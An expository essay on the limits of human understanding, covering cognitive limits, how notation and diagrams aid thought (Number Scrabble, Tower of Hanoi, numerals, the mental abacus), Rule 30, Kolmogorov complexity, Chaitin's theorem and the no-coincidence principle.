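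Readers may not notice when they lose track of a sentence's structure. Edward Gibson and James Thomas (1999) found that people accepted some doubly nested sentences just as readily when a verb was missing. An example is "The letter that the lawyer who the company hired arrived on Monday", which has no verb for what the lawyer did with the letter.

This limit depends partly on experience. Shravan Vasishth and colleagues (2010) found that German readers, unlike English readers, tended to notice the missing verb. German subordinate clauses usually end with their verbs, so German readers have had much more practice at waiting for them. Dutch has similar clauses, and in a later study by Stefan Frank and colleagues, Dutch speakers were sensitive to the missing verb in Dutch but not in English. A fixed memory limit would not explain why the same people did better in Dutch than in English.

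Psychologists have also studied how many nested mental states people can follow, as in "Ann suspects that Bob knows that Carol hopes that Dan believes that Eve wants to leave", which has five levels. Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall (1998) told people short stories and asked them questions at different levels. People did fairly well up to the fourth level but got more than half of the questions wrong at the fifth. Many researchers came to treat five as the normal limit.

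Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues (2015) reported that people could manage at least seven levels, and that this might be easier when they watched the characters interact than when they heard a description. But Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) argued that the existing tests did not reliably measure this kind of reasoning. When they revised the tests, the share of correct answers at the fifth level fell from 80 percent to 17 percent. In a second study it was 15 percent, but it rose to 45 percent when participants had unlimited time, a large bonus for accuracy and a strategy for working through the levels.

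### An argument with eight variables

People might understand an AI system's argument that relates eight variables, despite the limit found in Halford's experiment, if they can split the argument into parts or merge some of its variables.

A lamp with eight switches that is on whenever an odd number of them are up is easy to understand. To predict whether it is on, a person can go along the row of switches and remember only whether the number of raised switches so far is odd or even. In statistical terms, though, the lamp is a pure eight-way interaction, because the effect of flipping one switch depends on the positions of the other seven. Halford's participants were already guessing when an interaction involved five variables.

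Halford's participants could also have split their problems into steps. With paper and enough time, a person could find the direction of a five-way interaction among 32 bars by subtracting the bars in pairs, then subtracting those differences in pairs, and so on for five rounds, which takes 31 subtractions (16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1). They would complete the description correctly, but they might be unable to explain in their own words how the five variables affect one another.

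A person can apply any rule about eight yes-or-no variables by combining at most two things at a time with "and", "or" and "not", even though the rule's full table has 2⁸ = 256 rows. Each step of a formal proof likewise uses only a few earlier lines. Relational complexity alone therefore cannot make a finite argument of this kind impossible to check in principle, although splitting it into small steps may make it extremely long.

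Understanding demands more, because the intermediate results have to mean something to the reader. A person can explain "odd so far" and use it for a lamp with 80 switches. If an engineer had wired the eight switches by filling in the 256 rows at random, a person could still look up the answer, but the lamp would have no structure they could use, and they would learn nothing about other lamps from the intermediate steps.

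People struggle to plan steps for a problem whose structure they cannot represent, so finding a good place to split an argument may require a more capable mind. An AI system that can relate eight variables at once might also be able to divide the argument into parts that people can follow, much as a teacher gives students a method they could not have invented.

An explanation that merges variables to make them easier to follow may merge too much. A system recommending a treatment might explain that the drug suits older patients, when the drug's effect depends on age, kidney function, dose and the patient's other medicines together. The explanation would be easy to grasp and right for most patients, so doctors would have little reason to doubt it. They could test it by looking for two patients of the same age for whom the system recommends different treatments. Finding such a pair would show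 that the recommendation depends on something the explanation leaves out.

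## Number Scrabble and the abacus: how notation and diagrams extend thought

A problem may be hard in one form and easy in another, even when both contain the same information. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Ann picks 8, Ben picks 5 and Ann picks 2. Ben can now take 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 or 9, and two of these choices lose.

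Ben can find them by working through the sums. If he takes 6, he threatens to win with 4, because 5 + 6 + 4 = 15, so Ann has to take 4. She then holds 8, 2 and 4, and can win with either 3 (8 + 4 + 3) or 9 (2 + 4 + 9). Ben can take only one of them. Taking 4 loses in the same way. The other four numbers are safe, but Ben would have to look several moves ahead to be sure of each one.

It is much easier to see this with the numbers in a square:

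| 8 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. As University of Kentucky's *Game of Fifteen* points out, no other three numbers do, so the game is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in disguise. Ann has two opposite corners and Ben has the centre. Experienced players know that Ben must not take either of the free corners, 4 and 6, because Ann would block him by taking the other and would then have two ways to complete a line.

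The square also shows why some numbers are better than others. The number 5 is in the centre, which lies on four lines, so it is part of four winning sums. The even numbers are in the corners and are each part of three, and the other odd numbers are on the edges and are each part of two.

Psychologists call two problems isomorphic if they have the same structure of positions and moves, however different they look. The game is often called Number Scrabble, and according to the web page *Number scrabble*, Herbert Simon used it to show how much representation matters. He suggested that solving a problem simply means representing it so that the solution becomes transparent, though he allowed that this might be an exaggeration. The psychologist John Michon, quoted in ideonexus' *Numerical Tic-Tac-Toe*, expected Number Scrabble and tic-tac-toe to feel different because the first calls for addition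 and subtraction and the second for a sense of space.

The square helps Ben only because he already knows noughts and crosses. Someone who had never played it would see the lines but might still walk into the trap.

### What a diagram saves

In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, Jill Larkin and Simon (1987) try to explain what people gain from a picture. They call two representations informationally equivalent if people can infer the same things from both. The representations are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. The list of numbers and the square are informationally equivalent but not computationally equivalent.

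One of their examples is a physics problem. A weight hangs from a rope that runs over pulley A and down to a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C helps hold up the second weight. If everything balances, how many times heavier is the second weight than the first?

Everyone to whom Larkin and Simon gave this problem reached for a pencil. With a sketch, the answer takes a few easy steps. If the first weight is 1, the rope over pulley A pulls with a force of 1 on each side, so pulley A carries 2. The rope that holds up pulley A therefore pulls with a force of 2 along its whole length. It runs under pulley C and pulls up on both sides, so C lifts with a force of 4. The second weight hangs from C and from the first rope, so it must be 4 + 1 = 5.

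Larkin and Simon modelled a problem solver who knew the relevant physics and compared two ways of storing the facts. When the facts were in a list of sentences, the solver had to go through 138 items to make seven inferences, because facts about the same rope were scattered through the list. When the facts were arranged by location, as in a diagram, the solver made the same seven inferences with almost no searching, because the facts needed for each step were next to each other and the solver could usually start the next step where the last one ended.

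A diagram saved a different kind of work in a geometry problem that asked for a proof that two triangles were congruent. The problem described a few lines and did not mention most of the angles and sides that the proof needed. A program working from sentences started with 15 facts and had to add 78 more about points, segments and angles, in 41 steps, before it could apply any theorem. Applying the theorems then took only five steps. A person who draws the figure can see most of those 78 facts.

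These figures come from models, not from experiments with people. They depend on the assumptions that a reader searches a list line by line and that seeing takes almost no effort, both of which favour the diagram. A careful reader who marked up the sentences would probably do better than the model.

Larkin and Simon also stress that a diagram is useful only to people who know how to draw conclusions from it. An experienced chess player sees at once that a column of the board is open, while a beginner sees only empty squares. Physics teachers often complain that their students refuse to draw diagrams, perhaps because the students have not yet learned how to use them.

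### Rules that nobody has to remember

People can also arrange objects so that a puzzle's rules are hard to break. Psychologists have often studied this with the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves objects of different sizes among three places, one at a time. Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Simon reported in 1985 that, among versions of the puzzle with the same underlying structure, the hardest took people about 16 times as long as the easiest.

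Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, varied only how many of the rules people had to remember. Besides the rule of moving one object at a time, their puzzle had two others. An object could go only to a place where it would be the largest, and only the largest object in a place could leave it. Each of 18 students solved three versions:

- With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all the rules.
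- With rings on poles, the largest ring was always on top, so no other could leave, and they had two rules to memorise.
- With full cups of coffee, a small cup on top of a larger one would have made the coffee spill, and a cup could not leave from under another, so they had to memorise only the rule about moving one cup at a time.

The students were faster, took fewer moves and made fewer mistakes with the coffee than with the oranges. Results for the rings fell in between, but the difference between rings and coffee was small enough to be due to chance. Every mistake broke a memorised rule rather than one the objects enforced.

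The coffee also seems to have helped students find a good strategy, which is to move the smallest object to its destination first, leaving a puzzle with two objects. They did this in 16 of the 18 games with coffee, but in only 11 with oranges and 10 with rings. Zhang and Norman suggest that the cups made it more obvious that the smallest had to go first, and that students who were not busy remembering rules had more attention for planning.

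However, few of the students could state the built-in rules afterwards, even though they had followed them perfectly. This suggests that a well-designed object can help people perform a task better without making them better at explaining it.

In another experiment, 36 students solved versions of the puzzle in which position, size or colour showed its current state. They did best with position, which may partly explain why a square of numbers works so well.

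### Multiplying 73 by 27

Numerals are a much older way to make thinking easier. LXXIII and XXVII stand for the same numbers as 73 and 27, but multiplying with Roman numerals is very different.

To multiply 73 by 27 with Hindu–Arabic numerals, people multiply 73 by 7 to get 511, then multiply 73 by 2 to get 146 and write it one place to the left, which makes it 1,460. Adding the two rows gives 1,971. They need to know the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 and how to carry, but they don't need to think about the size of the numbers, because each digit's column determines its value.

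With Roman numerals, one can split XXVII into X, X, V, I and I and multiply LXXIII by each of them:

- Multiplying by X turns L into D, X into C and I into X, which gives DCCXXX. Doing this twice gives MCCCCLX (1,460).
- Multiplying by V gives CCCLXV (365).
- Multiplying by I twice gives CXXXXVI (146).

Putting all the symbols together gives one M, eight Cs, two Ls, six Xs, two Vs and one I. Two Vs make an X, five Xs make an L, two Ls make a C, and five Cs make a D, so the answer is MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971.

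This method works, and in some ways it is easier, because adding means collecting symbols and trading groups of them for larger ones, and there are fewer products to learn. But the size of each part depends on its symbol, so the person has to remember that X times L is D and that V times L is CCL, while keeping track of a growing number of letters.

Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman analysed the difference more exactly using Greek numerals, in which a separate letter stands for each unit, each ten and each hundred. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993), they divide the multiplication of two terms into five steps. For 40 × 300, which in Greek letters is μ × τ, the steps are roughly these:

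| Step | 40 × 300 | μ × τ |
|---|---|---|
| Find the power of ten in each number | see it from the position of the digit | remember that μ is a number of tens and τ a number of hundreds |
| Add the powers | count places: 1 + 2 = 3 | add them mentally |
| Find the basic digits | remember that 4 is four and 3 is three | remember that μ is four tens and τ is three hundreds |
| Multiply the digits | recall that 4 × 3 = 12 | recall that 4 × 3 = 12 |
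| Put the power back | write three zeros after the 12 | remember how to write twelve thousand |

With Hindu–Arabic numerals, people can do three of the five steps on paper, but with Greek numerals they have to do all five mentally. In a longer article, *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995), Zhang and Norman use multiplication to argue that difficult arithmetic requires people to combine information in their heads with information on the page.

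The comparison is a little unfair to the Romans, who did not multiply this way. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, people calculated by moving counters on a board marked with lines for ones, tens and so on, and used the numerals to write down the results. The lines served much the same purpose as the columns in a modern sum. De Cruz, Neth and Schlimm (2010), in *The cognitive basis of arithmetic*, call for a more balanced view of the strengths and weaknesses of different number systems. Which system is best depends on the other tools a person has.

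A good notation can also hide the reasons for what people do. Many adults can multiply 73 by 27 but would struggle to explain why the second row moves one place to the left. (It moves because the 2 in 27 means 20.)

### An abacus in the head

In several Asian countries, children learn to calculate on an abacus and then without one, by imagining the beads. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. To add 8 to 7, a user adds a bead in the tens column and removes two beads from the ones column, which leaves 15. The user only needs to know that adding 8 is the same as adding 10 and removing 2, not that 7 + 8 = 15. After enough practice, people can make these movements on an imagined abacus, and experts can compete with someone using a calculator.

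Calculating on an imagined abacus seems hard to reconcile with the limits of working memory, since an abacus showing a three-digit number may have more than a dozen beads in play. In *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who used the technique. They concluded that the children stored each column as a separate unit that included the arrangement of its beads. Distracting the children with speech disturbed their calculations relatively little, which suggests that they were not relying on words.

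Discover's *A Mental Abacus Lets Math Whizzes Bypass Language* reports no clear limit on how many numbers the children could add one after another, but they did much worse when the numbers had more than three digits. Each new number in a list changes beads in the same columns, while longer numbers need more columns. Three or four columns is about the number of chunks that Cowan found people could hold. The children had learned the structure of the abacus, but they could not hold as many columns in their heads as a 13-column wooden abacus keeps in view.

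Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa found in 1983 that Japanese abacus grand experts had digit spans far above normal but ordinary spans for letters and the names of fruit. Like S.F., the runner who learned to recall 79 digits, they had improved their memory for one kind of material.

Barner, Frank and others also tested whether learning the technique helps children more generally, in a three-year randomised trial with 204 children in India. Those who learned it became better at arithmetic than the control group, but their basic cognitive abilities did not change. Children who started with better spatial working memory gained more from the lessons. *A one-year classroom-randomized trial of mental abacus instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018) found no significant advantage in calculation or cognitive abilities after a year. The older children showed some hints of understanding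 place value better, but the researchers advised caution about using the method as a short-term programme. The results most likely differ because a year isn't long enough for children to learn to picture the beads reliably.

### Moving things in order to think

People also use objects to think without any notation. In the video game Tetris, players turn and shift falling pieces to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994) noticed that players often turned a piece more than they needed to and then turned it back. They estimated that a quarter turn takes about a tenth of a second, plus two tenths to choose the button, whereas imagining the turn takes about a second. Turning a piece was therefore a faster way to find out whether it fitted than imagining the turn. Kirsh and Maglio called such moves epistemic actions because players make them to find something out rather than to get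 closer to the goal.

*Distributed Cognition* (2000) concludes more broadly from such work that people can use the physical world as more than extra memory. They can also use it to reorganise a task so that it calls on different abilities, as Ben does when he replaces sums with lines.

The best players may not work this way. Marc Destefano, John Lindstedt and Wayne Gray (2011) found that players made fewer of these extra moves as they became more skilled. Perhaps people outgrow the need to turn the piece, or perhaps experts recognise the right place before they have any reason to turn it.

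Cognitive offloading (using the outside world to reduce mental work) can also have drawbacks. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne (1998) gave people a sliding-tile puzzle and made each move either easy or laborious. People with the laborious version planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff (2021) had people copy patterns that they could look back at. Those who looked back more copied the patterns better but remembered less of them later. This memory loss almost disappeared when people had to look back often but knew that a memory test was coming, so it depends partly on people's goals.

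The drawbacks may be greater when the tool does the reasoning as well as the storage. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with practice math problems. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students with only their books and notes, but 17 percent lower on a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers mostly avoided this harm. Students who copy an answer may skip choosing and carrying out the steps, which they still have to do when they work out a sum on paper.

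### What a notation can show

AI systems could help people understand difficult material by inventing diagrams and notations, and researchers have begun to test the simpler part of this task. Max Ku and colleagues (2025) built TheoremExplainAgent, which writes code for animated videos explaining theorems, and tried it on 240 theorems from mathematics and the sciences. Using o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, it finished a video for about 94 percent of them, though many videos had small layout flaws. The scores came from automated measures, so they are weak evidence of whether viewers would understand a theorem better. A more useful test would give two groups the same proof, only one with the machine's diagrams, and then ask both to use the idea on a new problem.

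Most of these videos explained theorems for which people already had good pictures. It would be far more impressive for a machine to find the equivalent of the magic square for a result that nobody understands. People could check such a discovery quickly even if they could never have made it, just as anyone can check the square by adding up its rows, columns and diagonals. A map of which parts of a formal proof depend on which others is a modest version of the same thing.

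But a diagram can help in this way only if the problem has a structure that matches it. Number Scrabble turns into noughts and crosses only because its eight winning sums overlap in exactly the same way as the eight lines on the board. If we instead chose eight winning sets of three numbers at random, there would be about 44 billion possible choices. Only 45,360 of them match the lines of a three-by-three square, a chance of about one in a million.

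Other pictures might help with some of the remaining games, and players could keep a card listing eight winning sets. A card would not work for a game with a million numbers and a billion winning sets. If the sets followed a pattern, somebody might find a drawing or formula that revealed it, but if the organisers had chosen them at random, no notation would make the list much shorter.

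## Rule 30 and Chaitin's theorem: facts with no short explanation

A process that involves no chance may still produce facts with no short explanation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram found a famous example, which he called Rule 30, in the early 1980s.

Rule 30 works on an endless row of cells, each black or white. It produces a new row underneath, then another below that, and so on. The colour of a new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours:

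- If the upper-left cell is white, the new cell is black when at least one of the other two is black.
- If the upper-left cell is black, the new cell is black only when both of the other two are white.

Anyone can work out the first few rows with a pencil, starting from a single black cell. In the table, 1 stands for black and 0 for white, and all cells further out are white.

| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
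|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 0 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 0 |

The middle cell of row 3 is white because all three cells above it are black. MathWorld, an online mathematics reference, lists the middle cells of rows 8 to 14 as 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, where 0 is white and 1 is black.

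The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell in row one billion is to keep filling in rows. About 5 × 10¹⁷ cells can affect the answer, so a person colouring one cell a second would need about 16 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. A computer has done the work, and the Wolfram Data Repository's *A Billion Bits of the Center Column of the Rule 30* contains the first billion middle cells. We can look up the colour, but nobody can explain it except by pointing to the computation that produced it.

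Some similar rules do have a shortcut. In Rule 150, a new cell is black when an odd number of the three cells above it are black. Wolfram's *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* gives a formula for the column next to the middle one, which amounts to halving the row number until it is odd. The cell is black if the number of halvings is odd. Halving one billion nine times gives 1,953,125, so the cell in row one billion is black. This calculation takes less than a minute and shows why the cell is black.

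### Is there a shortcut for Rule 30?

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less work than running it. He suspects that Rule 30 and many systems in nature are irreducible. If he is right, people haven't missed a much shorter calculation, because none exists.

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the middle column:

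- Does it ever start repeating?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell always take at least about n steps of work?

The question about work is one way of asking whether Rule 30 is irreducible. According to the project website Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, all three questions were still open in October 2026.

In 1986 Erica Jen proved a weaker result, that two columns cannot both settle into a repeating cycle. For neighbouring columns, the proof uses the fact that the two columns determine the one to their left, because only one colour for the upper-left cell fits the other three cells. If both columns repeated from some row onwards, every column to their left would repeat on the same cycle from that row. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full cycle after that row, then turns black when the growing pattern reaches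 it, so it can't already be repeating.

Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever becomes permanently black or white. For a column to stay white from some row onwards, the cells to its left in that row would eventually have to alternate between black and white forever. This can't happen in a pattern that grows from one cell, because each row has only finitely many black cells. Condrey's method does not settle whether a column could end up alternating between the two colours.

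A machine with a few internal states can give the colour of any cell in the Rule 150 column by reading the row number one binary digit at a time, starting from the last digit. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine of this kind would need at least 8,191 states for the middle column of Rule 30. The result does not rule out larger machines.

The rest of the evidence comes from experiments. Of the first billion middle cells, 500,025,038 are black, which is 50,076 more than are white. A billion tosses of a fair coin would typically give an excess of about 32,000 heads or tails, so this is unremarkable. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and neural networks and found no regularity. But a pattern can look random for a while and then become regular. The middle column of one four-colour rule seems random for 251 steps and then appears to stay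 the same colour.

Researchers know more about Rule 110, which belongs to the same family of 256 rules. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes how to choose a starting row so that Rule 110 carries out the work of any Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer. Some computations provably take a very long time, so no method can predict Rule 110 quickly for every starting row. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) takes Cook's result to mean that finding a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence. The proof does not establish this, because there may still be a shortcut for a particular starting row, or one that saves much of the work without being quick.

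In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye formalize the idea by defining a process as irreducible if every way of computing its nth state has to follow essentially the same path as the simulation. They prove that no method can compute the nth state of such a process faster than an efficient simulation. Nobody has shown that any process meets this definition, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) describes the existence of such processes as an open mathematical problem.

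### Why most strings have no short description

The middle column of Rule 30 may be hard to predict, but it is easy to describe. A program of a few lines can print its first billion cells. Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, measures how short a description can be. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, defines it for strings of 0s and 1s. We fix a programming language U, and the complexity C(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program y that makes U print x:

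C(x) = min{ |y| : U(y) = x }

The definition ignores how long the program takes to run. The choice of language matters little for long strings, because a program written in one language will work in another if we put a translator in front of it. A string's complexity in the two languages can therefore differ by at most the length of the translator. A few extra symbols made a big difference for the tiny categories that Feldman's participants learned, but they make almost none for a string of a million bits.

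We can show by counting that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. To shorten one by more than 10 bits, we need a program of 9 bits or fewer, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 of those. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the strings can have such a short program. The same bound holds for longer strings. For this reason, Shen warns against buying software that supposedly shrinks every long file to 90 percent of its size.

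A string is incompressible if its complexity is about equal to its length. Background knowledge can shorten the description of a string only by about as much information as the knowledge contains. For example, someone who has memorised an incompressible string of a million bits can describe it in a word, but first had to learn the million bits.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin arrived at the same measure of complexity independently as an undergraduate, and later used it to prove a limit on what formal systems can show. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. Suppose that we have a system in which people can only prove true statements, and that we write a program to search it:

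1. The program goes through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops at the first proof of a statement of the form "the complexity of string x is greater than 100,000", and prints x.
2. The program has to contain the axioms, the rules and the number 100,000, which takes only 17 bits to write. Suppose that the whole program is 50,000 bits long.
3. If the program finds such a proof and prints x, then the complexity of x is at most 50,000, because a program of that length has just printed it.
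4. But the proof established that the complexity of x is greater than 100,000. Everything provable in the system is true, so this is a contradiction, and the program can never find such a proof.

The system therefore cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 100,000 bits. The same argument works for every larger number, since even one billion takes only 30 bits to write. The 50,000-bit length is only an illustration, but Shen estimates that the limit is at most roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and language.

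If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000, because fewer than one in 2⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹ strings of that length have a complexity of 100,000 or less. Yet nobody could prove this about your string from the usual axioms of set theory, which are enough for almost all of mathematics. Enough coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string whose complexity is above the limit of a given formal system of this kind, but *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) proves that no algorithm can produce one for every such system.

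Chaitin's theorem shows that every such system has a limit, but a system with a higher limit is not necessarily better at mathematics. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) suggests that the limit is roughly the complexity of the system's axioms and rules, which can make it look like a measure of how much the system can prove. Raatikainen argues against this reading in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, and points out in the online discussion *Chaitin vs Friedman* that, with a suitable way of encoding programs, a very weak theory of arithmetic and the usual set theory have the same limit.

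### Omega, and what "true for no reason" means

Chaitin found a more striking case in the number Omega, the probability that a computer will eventually stop if we choose each bit of its program by tossing a coin.

Suppose that only three programs in a toy language ever stop, and that they are 10, 110 and 11100. The chance of producing 10 by tossing a coin for each digit is 1/4. For 110 it is 1/8, and for 11100 it is 1/32. Omega is the sum, 13/32, which is 0.01101 in binary. A real programming language has infinitely many programs that stop, and the digits of its Omega go on forever.

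In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The first N digits of Omega would settle this for every program of up to N bits. In the toy example, suppose we know that Omega starts with 0.011, which is 3/8. We run all the programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that stop. Once 10 and 110 have stopped, the total is 3/8. Any other program of three bits or fewer would add at least 1/8, bringing the total to at least 1/2, and Omega would then have to start with 0.1. So none of the other programs that short will ever stop.

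Chaitin concluded that a program must be about N bits long to print the first N digits of Omega. A similar limit applies to proofs. If the axioms and rules of a system amount to N bits, people can use it to settle at most N digits plus a constant. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin put this constant at 7,581 for one version of the theory. In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu calculated the first 64 digits of Omega for a particular language. But any fixed set of axioms can settle only finitely many digits, and people could establish the rest only by assuming more.

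Each of these digits follows from the definition of Omega and from facts about which programs stop. Chaitin's description of them in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* as mathematical facts that are "true for no reason" is therefore too strong if taken literally. *The Halting Probability Omega* gives a more careful version, that there is no reason simpler than the facts themselves. A theory of the digits would have to be about as long as the list of digits it explained.

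Chaitin connects this to understanding with the slogan "comprehension is compression". A theory as long as its data explains nothing, since anybody could produce one by copying out the data. This seems right, but compression is not enough for comprehension. Rule 30 compresses a billion cells into two sentences, and we still can't say whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run.

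### Short proofs from new axioms

Some facts have proofs, but only enormous ones. Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that the length of a proof can depend heavily on which system people use. Consider this statement about a formal system S:

"This statement has no proof in S with fewer than a trillion symbols."

Suppose that S is consistent, meaning that people cannot use it to prove both a statement and its opposite. If the statement had a proof in S shorter than a trillion symbols, people could also use S to check that proof and conclude that the statement was false, so S would be inconsistent. The statement therefore has no proof that short, which makes it true. It has a longer proof in S, which checks every string of fewer than a trillion symbols and confirms that none of them proves the statement. Because the statement is true, this proof must be at least a trillion symbols long.

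If we add the axiom that S is consistent, the first half of the previous paragraph becomes a proof, of ordinary length even with every step written out. Gödel's speed-up theorem generalises this. We can choose a formula that grows as fast as we like, such as 10 to the power n, and some statements will have a proof of length n in the stronger system but no proof shorter than 10 to the power n in the weaker one.

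New concepts can have the same effect. In 1987 the logician George Boolos described a property that the number 1 has, and that the next number has whenever a number has it. He then defined a gigantic number and asked for a proof that it has the property. Most people see immediately that it must. But in ordinary logic, which can refer to individual numbers but not to sets of them, every proof has more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. In a logic that can also refer to sets of numbers, the proof takes about a page.

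These examples weaken any argument that infers limits on human understanding from the length of a proof. If a proof is too long to read, a reader may need a new axiom or concept more than extra time. A very capable machine might supply one, and people could adopt it, since axioms and definitions are usually short. They would still have to decide whether to believe a new axiom, because they could not prove it from the old ones. Chaitin suggests that mathematicians should sometimes accept axioms because they explain a lot, as physicists do with laws.

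Nobody knows how much this helps with simpler statements, such as those a computer could settle by trying every combination of true and false. *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories* (2025) shows that certain new axioms would greatly shorten some proofs of such statements, but the result depends on the unproved assumption that no proof system is the best possible.

A short new axiom can make a proof enormously shorter, but it helps much less with incompressible facts such as the digits of Omega. Because the axiom contains little information, it settles only a few more digits.

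### Asking a coarser question

A person who wants to understand a system may not care about every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) made this point in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, in response to Wolfram's suggestion that irreducibility explains why people find complex systems so hard to predict.

Their method, called coarse-graining, replaces each block of cells with a single cell and looks for a rule that works on the blocks. The new rule has to be exact, meaning that running the original rule and then summarising the result must give the same picture as summarising first and then running the new rule.

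Rule 146 is a good example because we can check it by hand. A new cell is black when all three cells above it are black, or when the middle one is white and exactly one of the others is black. From a random starting row, the pattern looks disorderly. But suppose we group the cells in threes, call a block black if all three of its cells are black, and look only at every third row. A block is then black exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black three rows earlier.

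This works because, in Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row above. Those five can only come from seven, and those seven from nine, which make up three whole blocks. A stretch of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three rows, so anyone can work out without running Rule 146 that a stretch of 101 blocks shrinks to a single block after exactly 150 rows.

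Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of many rules, including some rules that are probably irreducible. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) notes that even Rule 110 could be coarse-grained into a much simpler, predictable system. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

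But a correct coarse-grained prediction can leave out nearly everything that happens. In a random starting row for Rule 146, only about one block in eight is black, so the coarse picture soon turns completely white. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-grained version for 16 of the 256 rules, including Rule 30. They did not know whether there was a deeper reason or whether they had not searched far enough.

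### Does anybody want these facts explained?

Hardly anyone would ask about the facts that provably have no short explanation. Chaitin admits in *The Limits of Mathematics* that he doesn't know why anyone would want to prove what the digits of Omega are. Nobody expects a reason for the result of a particular series of coin tosses, either. The limit would matter more if it applied to questions people care about. The best candidates may be chess endings and theorems that have been settled only by exhaustive search.

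There is also reason to doubt that incompressibility ever makes the proof of a famous theorem hard to understand. A short program could go through all possible proofs in order and stop at the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that program would be a complete description of the proof, if one exists. The same method works for any short statement that has a proof, so every such statement has a proof with low Kolmogorov complexity, however many lines it fills. But the program would run for an absurdly long time. If long proofs of short theorems resist explanation, the reason must be the amount of work needed to get from the statement to the proof, as with Rule 30, rather than a lack of pattern, as in a series of coin tosses.

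The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a more hopeful idea, the no-coincidence principle, which holds that anything in mathematics that would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. For example, the number e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Number theorists can explain this apparent fluke using a special property of the number 163.

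The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, turned the principle into a precise conjecture in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits that turn one string of 3n bits into another. When n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. Having none would be an astonishing coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such cases has an explanation that is not too long and that a computer can check quickly, whereas almost no random circuit has anything that would pass the same check. The centre hopes to find similar explanations for how neural networks behave, since they are also too large to test on every input.

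The no-coincidence principle is compatible with Chaitin's results, because the digits of Omega look like coin tosses and so contain no coincidence to explain. The near balance of black and white in Rule 30 is also what chance would produce, so the principle does not imply that there is a reason for it. Where the principle does apply, the explanation may still be too long for people. The conjecture allows the explanation's length to grow in proportion to the size of the circuit, or to some fixed power of it, so a circuit with a trillion parts might need an explanation with a trillion steps.

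### Which limits apply to machines

Chaitin's limit applies to any reasoner that follows fixed rules from a finite set of assumptions, however fast it is. A more powerful machine could have better axioms, but it could not prove that a long series of coin tosses is incompressible unless those axioms contained about as much information as the series. It could not find a short description of such a series either, because there isn't one.

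If Rule 30 is irreducible, a machine also has to run it step by step. But a machine can do in an afternoon what would take a person billions of years, so it can establish facts that no person could work out. It still wouldn't find a simpler reason for those facts, because none would exist.

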